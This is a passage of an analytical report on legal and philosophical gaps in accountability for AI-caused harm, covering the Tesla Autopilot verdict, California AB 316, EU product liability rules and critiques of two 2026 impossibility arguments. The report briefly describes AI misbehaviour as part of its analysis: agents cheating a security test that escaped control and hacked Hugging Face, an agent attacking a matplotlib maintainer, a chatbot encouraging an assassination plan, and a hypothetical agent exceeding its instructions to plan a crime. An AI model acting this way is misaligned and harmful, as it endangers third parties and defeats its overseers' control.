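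Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim because Tesla did not owe the plaintiffs the direct duty that such a claim requires, according to the defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*. Moffatt, who had won on a similar claim, was a customer, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo had bought nothing from Tesla and relied on nothing it said. Bystanders have to use product liability instead. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot where it was not designed to work and did too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Neither argument required anyone to show why the software failed to stop the car that night, so a jury could judge the decision to allow Autopilot on that road without reading the code.

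In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation was only Tesla's third of about $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the plaintiffs could not collect the driver's share from the company. The punitive damages, civil law's nearest equivalent to a fine, were far larger than the compensation.

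The case also shows how easily a company can pay plaintiffs without having to explain what happened. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If it had accepted, the plaintiffs would have been paid without a jury judging the company's conduct. There were also suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, which would have kept part of the account even from the court.

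Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. In a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), business groups ask the appeal court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", the opposite of Learned Hand's view of the tugs' radios. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

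### The defence that California removed

California legislated against the kind of argument that Rivers rejected. Its bill AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The lawmakers acted preemptively. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) identified no defendant who had ever won with such an argument. Its only example of a defendant trying one is *Moffatt*, taken from a news report that presents "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words. In the decision, Rivers uses the phrase to summarize an argument that the airline never spelled out.

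The section creates no new liability. A landlord might let an AI agent run a building's heating. One freezing night the agent turns the boiler off, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture. The landlord can't defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But to win in negligence, the tenant must still prove that the landlord failed to take ordinary care, perhaps by giving the agent control of the boiler without setting a minimum temperature, and that this failure caused the damage. The section expressly lets the landlord present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. He can reply that the pipe was corroded and would have burst anyway, that nobody could have foreseen an agent turning off the heating in a frost, or that the installer wired the controls wrongly.

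The California bill still lets defendants argue that a harm was unforeseeable, partly because of its opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, and the Senate clarified it on 2 September 2025. Foreseeability is the legal form of Matthias's argument, so defendants can still use that argument. They can no longer defend themselves by saying that the machine did it, but they can say that no careful person would have expected it to. They must therefore talk about what people knew and did, which is what an account should be about. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

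### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has gone further for people injured by products. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability remains strict. The directive settles an old doubt by counting software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

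The directive also covers products that, like Matthias's lift, change after delivery. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if it came from software, an update or a missing update within the manufacturer's control.

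To address opacity, the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once an injured person has made her claim plausible. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an accessible and understandable form. If she still cannot prove her claim, the directive provides presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut.

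| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
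| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Of the presumptions, the one about technical complexity matters most for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system's features make her case hard to prove. She still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, which will often require an expert. When a network can't be interpreted, the presumption can therefore put the manufacturer at a disadvantage, whereas ordinary rules of proof would usually disadvantage the injured person.

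Under the directive, several contributors can be liable for the same harm, including the maker of a component such as an AI model. They are then liable jointly and severally. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can pursue the importer. A shop that can't name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of being asked can become liable itself.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence, but where it still applies, the first victims of a new kind of failure may get nothing under the directive.

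The directive also limits claims to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. The executive who missed his meeting on the 34th floor could not claim, and neither could Mobley or the refused loan applicant.

### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims of this other kind. It would have left each country to decide which harms to compensate and when someone is at fault, but it would have made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI. Where a defendant had broken a duty of care, they could also have presumed, in certain conditions, that the breach led to what the AI did. The refused applicant would still have needed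 a fault and a loss that her national law recognised.

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the lawmakers. It left open whether it would try another approach. Axel Voss, who was guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that withdrawing it would leave companies and victims with legal uncertainty. The Commission's stated reason was political, and nobody had shown that such a law could not work. The product liability directive now contains similar presumptions.

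The applicant is left with discrimination law, data protection law and her country's ordinary rules on fault. The AI Act's duties on credit scoring might have given her records to rely on, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027.

### Agents from several companies

Each of the three lawsuits centred on one company that had offered its software to the public or sold it to people who did. Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the law is less ready for tasks that several AI agents share. A coordinating agent may split a task among agents it selects from other companies, without any person choosing the combination.

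Take a clinic whose agent asks another company's agent to summarise a patient's notes, and a third company's agent to order her medicine. The summary gives a dose without its unit, the ordering agent assumes the wrong one, and the patient gets too much. Srinivasan sees trouble for three doctrines:

- Product liability has special rules for parts, but they assume that a manufacturer chose the parts before the sale. Here software assembled the "product" while it was running.
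- Vicarious liability looks for someone who authorised what the agent did. The clinic authorised its own agent, and may not know that the others took part.
- Joint liability requires proof that each defendant contributed to the harm. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the patient can't show who left out the unit.

Srinivasan adds that AB 316 doesn't settle this, because it bars all of these companies from blaming the AI but doesn't determine which of them should pay.

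The missing record is the most serious of these problems and the easiest to fix. Srinivasan wants the law to require a log at every handover between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. Engineers have already published conventions for recording what agents do, but nothing obliges companies to use them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a US Senate bill from Mark Warner that would require consumer agents to record their actions and act only within a scope the user has authorised and can revoke.

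Even if complete logs showed that every agent had met its specification, the clinic and its supplier could still explain why they chose an agent that recruits others freely. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume the coordinating agent's developer to be mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. Such a rule may be unfair to some developers, but a legislature could use it to name someone who must pay even when nobody chose the combination of agents.

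### Operators whom nobody can find

Liability doesn't help a claimant who can't name a defendant. If the operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer had stayed silent, the maintainer would have had a legal complaint but no one to bring it against, even under strict liability.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, that borrows from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, counts as a Pomeranian, a nuisance with an owner who must put things right. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. An open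 model that thousands of people have copied and altered is a fox. Dangerous systems that no identifiable person controls are wolves, which people in medieval England killed.

Farrar offers an incident from July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a security test when they got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped OpenAI's control but could still be traced to the company, so in legal terms they were closer to a pit bull that had slipped its lead. The wolf comparison would fit an agent that pays for its own computing power and no longer has any link to the person who started it.

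Even then, someone started the agent and someone rents out the computers it runs on. Lawmakers could require hosting companies to check who their customers are, or to switch off agents without a registered owner. They could also set up a fund like those for hit-and-run victims, which would pay the people harmed but not give them an explanation. If the operator has covered every trace, even a working court can't supply that explanation. But the operator has then broken a duty, so under the test for a structural gap this is a failure of enforcement.

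### How exposed the makers of models are

The companies that make general-purpose models are often two or three contracts away from the person harmed. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for these developers. The law professor Christina Lee, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review, explains one reason. Agency law covers a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, who carries them out. A developer is neither, but can shape what an AI agent does through instructions the user never sees. A shopping agent, for instance, might favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing a principal's or an agent's duties on them.

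That is a gap in agency law only, and the user might still sue for a misleading commercial practice. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that the law of civil wrongs needs targeted refinement rather than an overhaul. He compares proving causation in AI cases to proving it in medical malpractice. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour may struggle to prove that earlier treatment would have saved her, because some patients die even when treated early. Courts have developed ways of handling that doubt, and they could handle doubt about what an unpredictable model caused in a similar way.

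Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, a manufacturer is usually liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a claimant who alleges a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible. In *Benavides*, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim based on Florida's established distinction between the two. That distinction fits software poorly, since every copy is identical and a fault in the training data is in all of them. Under Herbosch's proposal, a model's developer could be strictly liable for such a fault.

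Developers are protected partly because the law is unsettled, including on when US courts will treat a model as a product. Some of that protection may be deserved, because a hospital that uses a model for a purpose its developer clearly ruled out is a better defendant than the developer. *Mobley* suggests that courts will give more weight to what a supplier's software does than to what the supplier calls itself.

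### Crimes that need a guilty mind

The law can make a blameless company pay, but imprisoning a blameless person is much harder to justify. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal. The agent goes beyond its instructions, plans a crime, and hires people online to carry out the physical parts. The website RentAHuman already lets agents advertise physical tasks, and one advertisement was for someone to bring an agent's user a Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

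Suppose software acting for a user who wants nothing illegal hires a courier to carry a parcel of stolen goods. The courier doesn't know the goods are stolen, so he lacks the necessary guilty mind. Criminal law normally deals with unwitting helpers through the principle of innocent agency, which treats the person who used the helper as the one who committed the crime. But here the software used the courier, and it has no mind in the legal sense. Since the user wanted nothing illegal either, no one is guilty of a crime that requires intention or knowledge.

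This gap is narrower than it may sound. A user who wanted the parcel stolen is guilty no matter how many agents and couriers were involved in the theft. A user who knew the agent was likely to break the law and ran it anyway may be guilty of a crime that requires only recklessness. Krook's other scenarios, in which the user is anonymous or a team of agents makes it hard to tell who ordered what, are mainly problems of evidence.

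Krook also discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika in December 2021 that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. The judge who sentenced him found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what he did. Under English law, someone who gives even slight encouragement to a crime can be convicted if they intend to encourage it, so a human friend who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty too. The chatbot could not be guilty, but Chail was still held responsible for his crime.

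The philosopher John Danaher had described the wider problem in 2016, in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*. When someone does serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots take over more tasks, they will cause more of the harm. A robot can't deserve punishment, and its makers and users often won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor were culpably careless. The demand for punishment will then have no proper target. Danaher accepted that strict liability could cover compensation, but it can't satisfy this demand, since retribution depends on desert. He feared that people would punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law, though he also saw an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to give up retribution.

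For punishment, this gap meets the test for a structural one. If the users, makers and couriers all did their duty, none of them deserves prison, and good records and a working court wouldn't change that. They could still be called to explain what they did, even if none of them is punished.

Legislatures can create crimes that require no guilty mind, as they have for selling contaminated food. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where a risk is common knowledge, a separate offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, and strict-liability offences for developers whose systems endanger the public. Each would give prosecutors someone to charge. But convicting a courier who had no reason to suspect the parcel comes close to the scapegoating that Danaher feared. Fining a company that never tested whether its agent would break the law is easier to defend, because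 it could have done so.

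## Two arguments from 2026 that the gap cannot be closed

Even if there is a gap in punishment, people can still explain what they did, and someone can usually pay. Two papers from 2026 argue for a wider gap that people could not close by trying harder. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) offer a mathematical proof in *The Accountability Horizon*. Nguyen and colleagues use published papers and interviews to identify conditions that they think put accountability out of reach "regardless of effort".

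### A theorem about loops of people and AI

Tibebu and Shemtaga study groups in which people and AI systems influence one another, and call every member an agent, human or not. Suppose the lending bank uses one AI agent to score applications and another to turn the scores into proposed decisions. A credit manager accepts or rejects the proposals, and the scoring agent adjusts to her choices. The three form a loop in which each one's output affects the next. If the bank wrongly refuses people as a result, someone has to divide the responsibility among the three.

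The paper sets four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division of responsibility. In the table, ρᵢ is agent i's share of responsibility for a type of outcome. CEᵢ is how much the agent's action changed the probability of that outcome, and κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what the agent did and knew.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0 | Only agents who affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it |
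| Foreseeability Bound | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ | An agent's share can't exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome |
| Non-Vacuity | ρᵢ ≥ τ for at least one agent, where τ > 0 | Somebody bears at least a minimum share |
| Completeness | ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … = 1 | The shares add up to the whole |

The theorem also uses a measure of autonomy. An AI agent's executive autonomy is how often it takes actions its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two, so an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.89 scores about 0.8. The autonomy of the whole system, Λ, is the lowest score among the AI agents that share a loop with people.

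According to the theorem, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of agents in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a type of outcome that only the members of this loop can affect. By Attributability, nobody else can bear any responsibility for it.
2. The members can't fully predict the autonomous agents among them, and a lemma limits each member's κᵢ to 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can be larger than that, so all the shares together come to at most |C| × (1 − Λ).
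3. By Completeness, the shares must come to 1. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C|, then |C| × (1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is a contradiction.

The bank's loop has three members, so its threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If Λ is 0.8, each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility and all three together at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 that nobody bears. This contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity, which matters only if the minimum share is large. For example, a rule that somebody must bear at least half would lower the threshold to 0.5.

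Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to three imaginary systems. A hospital where physicians work with diagnostic and treatment models has a Λ of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667. A trading firm with ten people and eight trading agents is just below the same threshold, at 0.621. If its agents became a little more autonomous and Λ rose to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility would have no owner. In the third system, officials review documents drafted by AI, and their decisions don't go back to the AI during the same round of decisions. The theorem doesn't apply because there is no loop, and the paper concludes that somebody can always be accountable in such a system, however autonomous its AI is.

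The paper also tests the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems and finds no exceptions. But the program calculated the unassigned share from the same formula it was testing, so it was almost certain to find none. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that these experiments check only the model's consistency, and that nobody has yet measured the autonomy of real systems in this way.

### The same gap without AI

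The objections that follow are this report's own, except where they cite a source.

A driver overtakes on a blind bend, knowing there is a 5% chance of a crash. She crashes into a tree, and nobody else contributed to the crash. The Foreseeability Bound limits her share of the responsibility to at most 5%, and Attributability rules out assigning any to anyone else. The other 95% is unassigned, although the case involves no AI and no loop.

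She is plainly responsible for the crash, so something must be wrong with the axioms. Together, the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness require the probabilities that the agents could foresee to add up to at least 1. Any harm that everyone involved correctly thought unlikely, as most accidents are, can therefore leave some responsibility unassigned. The result also depends on how the harm is described. If the driver overtakes on that bend 100 times, the chance of at least one crash is over 99%, so she could bear nearly all the responsibility for "crashing at some point" but only 5% for each crash.

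Tibebu and Shemtaga support the Foreseeability Bound by citing work on "proportional causation", which they describe as the idea that liability should grow with the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. The axiom uses a different probability. Suppose a factory's fumes double a neighbour's risk of a rare cancer from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. If the neighbour gets the cancer, there is a 50% chance that the factory caused it, so proportional causation would make the factory pay half. The axiom would limit the factory's share to 0.02%, the probability beforehand that the neighbour would get the cancer.

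Strict liability is incompatible with the axiom, and even under negligence law, which does consider foresight, a careless person doesn't usually pay less because the harm was unlikely. The axiom is more appealing as a moral principle, but foresight matters to blame mainly because people use it to judge whether a risk is worth taking. A 5% risk of a crash is a large one to take to save a minute, and a driver who takes it can't excuse herself by pointing out that she would probably have been fine.

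The driver's case also undermines the other half of the paper's result, that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga construct one by dividing each agent's foresight, κᵢ, by the sum of everyone's κ. The resulting shares respect the Foreseeability Bound only if that sum is at least 1. If it were 0.5, every share would be twice as large as the axiom allows.

They justify this assumption with a legal test of causation, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. The driver's overtaking passes that test, even though the probability of a crash was only 5%. A cause doesn't have to make its effect likely, so the test can't show that the probabilities add up to 1. The hospital example has the same weakness. The paper's total "budget" for it is 2.475, well over the 1 that Completeness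 requires, but this figure is a ceiling on what the members could foresee, and what they actually foresaw might be far lower.

If being below the threshold guaranteed a legitimate division, a company could close any gap by adding one program that always does what its supervisor expects. Λ is the lowest score of any AI agent that shares a loop with people, and the paper's definition of an agent includes simple rule-based programs, so the added program would reduce Λ to zero.

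The formula also reverses the usual worry that more contributors make responsibility harder to assign. At an autonomy of 0.8, a loop of three leaves at least 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned. A loop of ten need not leave any unassigned, because its threshold is 0.9 and ten shares of up to 0.2 are enough to cover the whole. This seems to imply that a company would become easier to hold to account if it added seven members to the loop who understood as little as the first three.

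### From little information to a low probability

The proof relies on the lemma that no member of the loop can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the members have little information about what the autonomous agents will do, and therefore about the outcome, so each member's κᵢ must be low.

That last step doesn't follow. Suppose the bank's loop wrongly refuses somebody on 90 days in 100, and nothing that any one member knows or does changes this by more than a percentage point. The members have almost no information about whether today will be one of the bad days, but each can correctly put the chance at about 90%. If Λ is 0.8, the lemma would limit that figure to 20%.

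The paper's appendix contains a version of the argument that allows for this. It uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that an agent's κ is at most the outcome's base rate plus a term that depends on the agent's information. In the example, the base rate is 0.9, so the limit is at least 0.9 and the contradiction disappears. The appendix then combines this inequality with the paper's model of how agents act, but the result omits the base rate without explanation.

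A further problem is that the paper uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another on average. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) compares it with "maximal leakage", which measures how much an observation can improve someone's chance of guessing something hidden. Maximal leakage can exceed any multiple of mutual information. Suppose the credit manager sees the scoring agent's complete plans on one day in 100 and nothing on the other 99. On average she has about 1% of the information, but on that one day she can foresee exactly what the agent will do. The lemma has to hold on that day too, because κᵢ depends on what she knows when she acts.

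So the lemma can fail for a common harm, because the members know the harm is likely. For a rare harm, the members' foresight may be low enough to leave a remainder, but the driver's foresight was also that low. Autonomous AI can make outcomes harder to foresee. A correct version of the theorem would have to separate that effect from the effect of the harm being rare, which the threshold 1 − 1/|C| doesn't do.

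### Who is outside the loop

The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop has one, because an outsider's action doesn't change how the members respond to what they receive. But an outsider can change what they receive. If a director sets a monthly lending limit, the members receive a new number, and refusals may rise even though every member responds to numbers just as before. The paper's model permits connections of this kind.

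If the director affects the outcome, Attributability allows her a share of the responsibility. The lemma limits only the members' foresight, not hers. She might not have foreseen the refusals either, and including her may not bring the total to 1. But the proof then needs an extra argument about her, and she is the kind of person a regulator would want to question. Somebody at the bank also decided to connect the agents in a loop and could disconnect them.

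This person is also central to an earlier theorem about group decisions. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use the test that Jiang and Naumov applied to the factories, whether someone could have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. One of their examples is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers turning keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the President gives the order and an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

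Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision goes, one person could at some point have secured either result. In their example, a dean can approve a proposal, reject it or leave it to a committee of three. No committee member can guarantee either result alone, but the dean is responsible whatever happens because she could have decided the matter herself.

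A bank manager who could have read and decided an application but sent it to the loop is in the dean's position. The comparison fits a single application better than the thousands a bank receives, since no manager could read them all. The equivalence is also exact only where everyone can see what the others have already done. But the comparison suggests looking for the responsible person before the loop starts, whereas Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof excludes everyone outside the loop.

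Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that no amount of transparency, explanation or auditing can solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. This follows largely from how they define autonomy. Suppose the credit manager gets a live view of the scoring agent's working notes, which lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.89 to 0.7. Its overall score falls from 0.8 to 0.63, which brings the bank's loop below the threshold, even though the agent can still do everything it could do before. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this effect and classify it as a reduction in autonomy. A bank deciding whether to install the live view would reasonably conclude from their formula that it should.

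### Whether responsibility has to add up to one

Under Completeness, responsibility is a fixed amount, so one person's share leaves less for the others. People don't usually think about wrongdoing that way. If two men each fire a fatal shot at a third, each is fully guilty of murder.

Computer scientists have measured responsibility without this assumption. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. On their measure, a voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before hers decided the result. In the close election k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1 and the total is 6. In the unanimous election k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

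They also separate responsibility from what people knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman has a live bullet and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is each marksman's expected responsibility given what he knew. This keeps the sensible idea behind the Foreseeability Bound, because ignorance reduces blame. It creates no remainder, because blame doesn't limit responsibility and neither has to add up to 1.

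Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring a framework to assign only part of the responsibility. If it had to assign only 60%, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to 0.8. They prefer to require all of it, partly because courts reject partial allocation and may hold each of several defendants fully liable for a harm that can't be divided. But if two defendants are each liable for 100%, the shares total 200%, which Completeness also forbids. The legal practice they cite supports ensuring that the victim can recover in full, but it doesn't support requiring the shares to total exactly 1.

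The theorem's most important limit, which Tibebu and Shemtaga state openly, is that it covers only frameworks that divide responsibility among individual agents. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead, and say that if Attributability applied to the group as a whole, "the impossibility dissolves entirely". A bank is a group of this kind, and a regulator can ask it to explain a lending failure without first working out each agent's percentage of the responsibility.

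Even a division of responsibility that met all four axioms might be of little use to the refused applicant. Two of the three members of the loop are programs, so most of the responsibility could belong to software that can't justify the refusal to her or pay her anything. At an autonomy of 0.8, the credit manager, the only person in the loop, would bear at most a fifth of it. The paper's practical advice is a better contribution, and a bank could follow it whether or not the theorem is sound. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend that AI agents should not adapt to their human reviewers' responses in the middle of a decision, because people find it hard to foresee the results of a system that keeps adjusting to them.

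### Constitutive unaccountability

Nguyen and colleagues make a philosophical argument rather than a mathematical one. It starts from John Searle's idea that some roles exist only because an institution's rules create them. For example, someone who knows everything about running a business isn't a company director until a company makes her one. They think being accountable is a similar status, which institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. They call unaccountability "constitutive" when an arrangement of people, systems and institutions contains nobody who can fill this role.

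To find out when this happens, they searched a database of academic papers in March 2026 for work on AI and unaccountability. The search gave 472 results, and after following up citations and reading the candidates in full, they kept 15 papers. They then reread 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 with a technical perspective, seven with a legal perspective and seven with a "sociotechnical" perspective. They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into themes, and identified 20 conditions in nine categories.

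This method is a reasonable way to collect and organise what people think goes wrong, but it is less suited to showing that something is impossible, since a condition can appear in many papers and still be easy to remove. The team had also conducted the interviews for a different project, so it had not asked about every condition. One member coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the coding in regular meetings.

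An appendix to the paper rates how hard each condition is to overcome. Existing measures are enough for some. Others need new arrangements, such as different liability rules, which are possible but may meet resistance, and a few could not be overcome by any arrangement.

| Category | What goes wrong | What would overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many people, firms or AI agents share the work, or a powerful firm escapes the rules | Existing measures within one organisation, new arrangements elsewhere |
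| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the actor | Nothing, where the actor is an AI system; new arrangements, where people merely assume it |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are missing or unclear, or practitioners don't know them | New arrangements, but nothing within an arrangement that has no applicable rule |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to its source | Existing measures for explanation, new arrangements for tracing |
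| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand or feel consequences | Nothing, where the actor is an AI system |
| Temporal rationalization | The system is too fast to oversee, or oversight decays over time | New arrangements |
| Accountability displacement | Blame moves to other people, to the machine or to someone without authority | Existing measures for some forms, new arrangements for others |
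| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or ungovernable | New arrangements |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit and speed come before accountability | New arrangements |

Only three of the 20 conditions fall wholly into the group that no arrangement could overcome. A fourth, unclear regulation, falls partly into it, but only because a system can't satisfy a rule that nobody has written yet, and legislators can write one.

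### What "regardless of effort" means

Since the phrase refers only to effort within an existing arrangement, everything depends on what counts as part of the arrangement.

Nguyen and colleagues include opacity among their constitutive conditions, yet they also rate it as something that companies can overcome through documentation, disclosure and explanation "within current arrangements". If so, a company can deal with opacity by making an effort, and the phrase doesn't apply. They might answer that a company that starts documenting its models has changed its arrangement. But then the claim would be almost empty, because it would mean only that accountability is impossible as long as whatever prevents it remains in place. They also recommend training for practitioners who don't know the standards for their work, which would make little sense if no effort could help.

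The three conditions that do resist every remedy are that AI systems lack legal personhood, natural personhood, and the capacity to understand or experience consequences. Legislators could make an AI system a legal person, as the paper notes, but the system would still not feel a punishment. This may well all be true, but it shows only that the software can't be held accountable, and leaves open whether anybody else can. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, recognized this, saying "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog"; the professor would sue the owner.

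By the paper's definition, unaccountability is constitutive only where no suitable actor is available. But a bank can be held accountable for its scoring model, just as an owner can for a dog that bites. Nguyen and colleagues say that where accountability is conceptually out of reach, governments can shift it to people by making them liable regardless of fault, or can restrict the system's use. So the conditions that nobody can remove don't need to be removed, provided that the law holds a person or organisation responsible rather than the machine. These conditions are mainly a reason not to hold the AI itself accountable, since that would give victims a defendant that can't do what accountability requires.

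### Seventeen conditions in OpenClaw

Nguyen and colleagues turned each condition into a question and applied the 20 questions to OpenClaw, using its public documentation, a security analysis and the matplotlib maintainer's report of the attack on him. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were undue deference to the machine, claims that the system is too complex to govern, and putting profit ahead of accountability. They add that these might still exist in areas the three sources don't cover.

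OpenClaw's score of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues tested no other system for comparison. The three conditions about what software lacks are true of every AI system, including one whose operator answers every complaint the same day. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw's great autonomy may partly explain the result. They suggest applying the questions to credit scoring and medical devices, where regulation is stricter. That would better test whether systems with high scores tend to be ones that nobody answers for.

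Some of the answers also confuse the OpenClaw project with the agent that did the harm. The paper finds "nominal responsibility" (the person formally in charge has no power to intervene) because OpenClaw has no central off switch. This reasoning fits the project's developers, who can't stop other people's copies, but not the operator of this agent. Similarly, the project has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, but the maintainer's complaint was mainly against the one person running the agent.

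The most useful part of the framework may be its links between categories. Nguyen and colleagues looked for passages that described one condition as producing or strengthening another, and kept eight links, each supported by at least three passages. For instance, a larger network of contributors gives each firm more chances to shift blame. Opacity comes partly from commercial secrecy, so a regulator that funds better explanation tools may achieve less than it hoped if companies still profit from keeping their models secret. The evidence for these links comes from the statements of writers and interviewees, so it can't show how strong the links are. At least one link rests on logic rather than observation, because something that can't experience consequences can't suffer a sanction.

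Practitioners' ignorance of the standards for their work also came up in 20 interview passages, though none of the 15 papers discussed it. Companies that portray AI as ungovernable came up far more in the papers than in the interviews. These counts reflect how the team divided up the text and don't measure how common either problem is. Still, they give regulators a reason to check whether engineers know about a rule before concluding that it has failed.

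Nguyen and colleagues point out that the conditions don't stop every forum equally. A trade secret keeps journalists and the public from examining a model, but it doesn't stop a body with the power to demand disclosure. A court can't formally sanction an operator nobody can identify, but a professional community may still pass judgment, as the open-source community did on the agent's post. They admit that their framework doesn't yet cover which conditions disable which forums. The answer matters in practice to the refused applicant, because an ombudsman acting for her may be able to get past a condition that blocks her own inquiries.

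## Arguments that the gap does not exist, is not special to AI, or does no harm

The two papers from 2026 try to prove that people can't close the gap. Other writers think that the gap doesn't exist, that it is much older than AI, or that leaving it open does little harm.

### Tigard's denial

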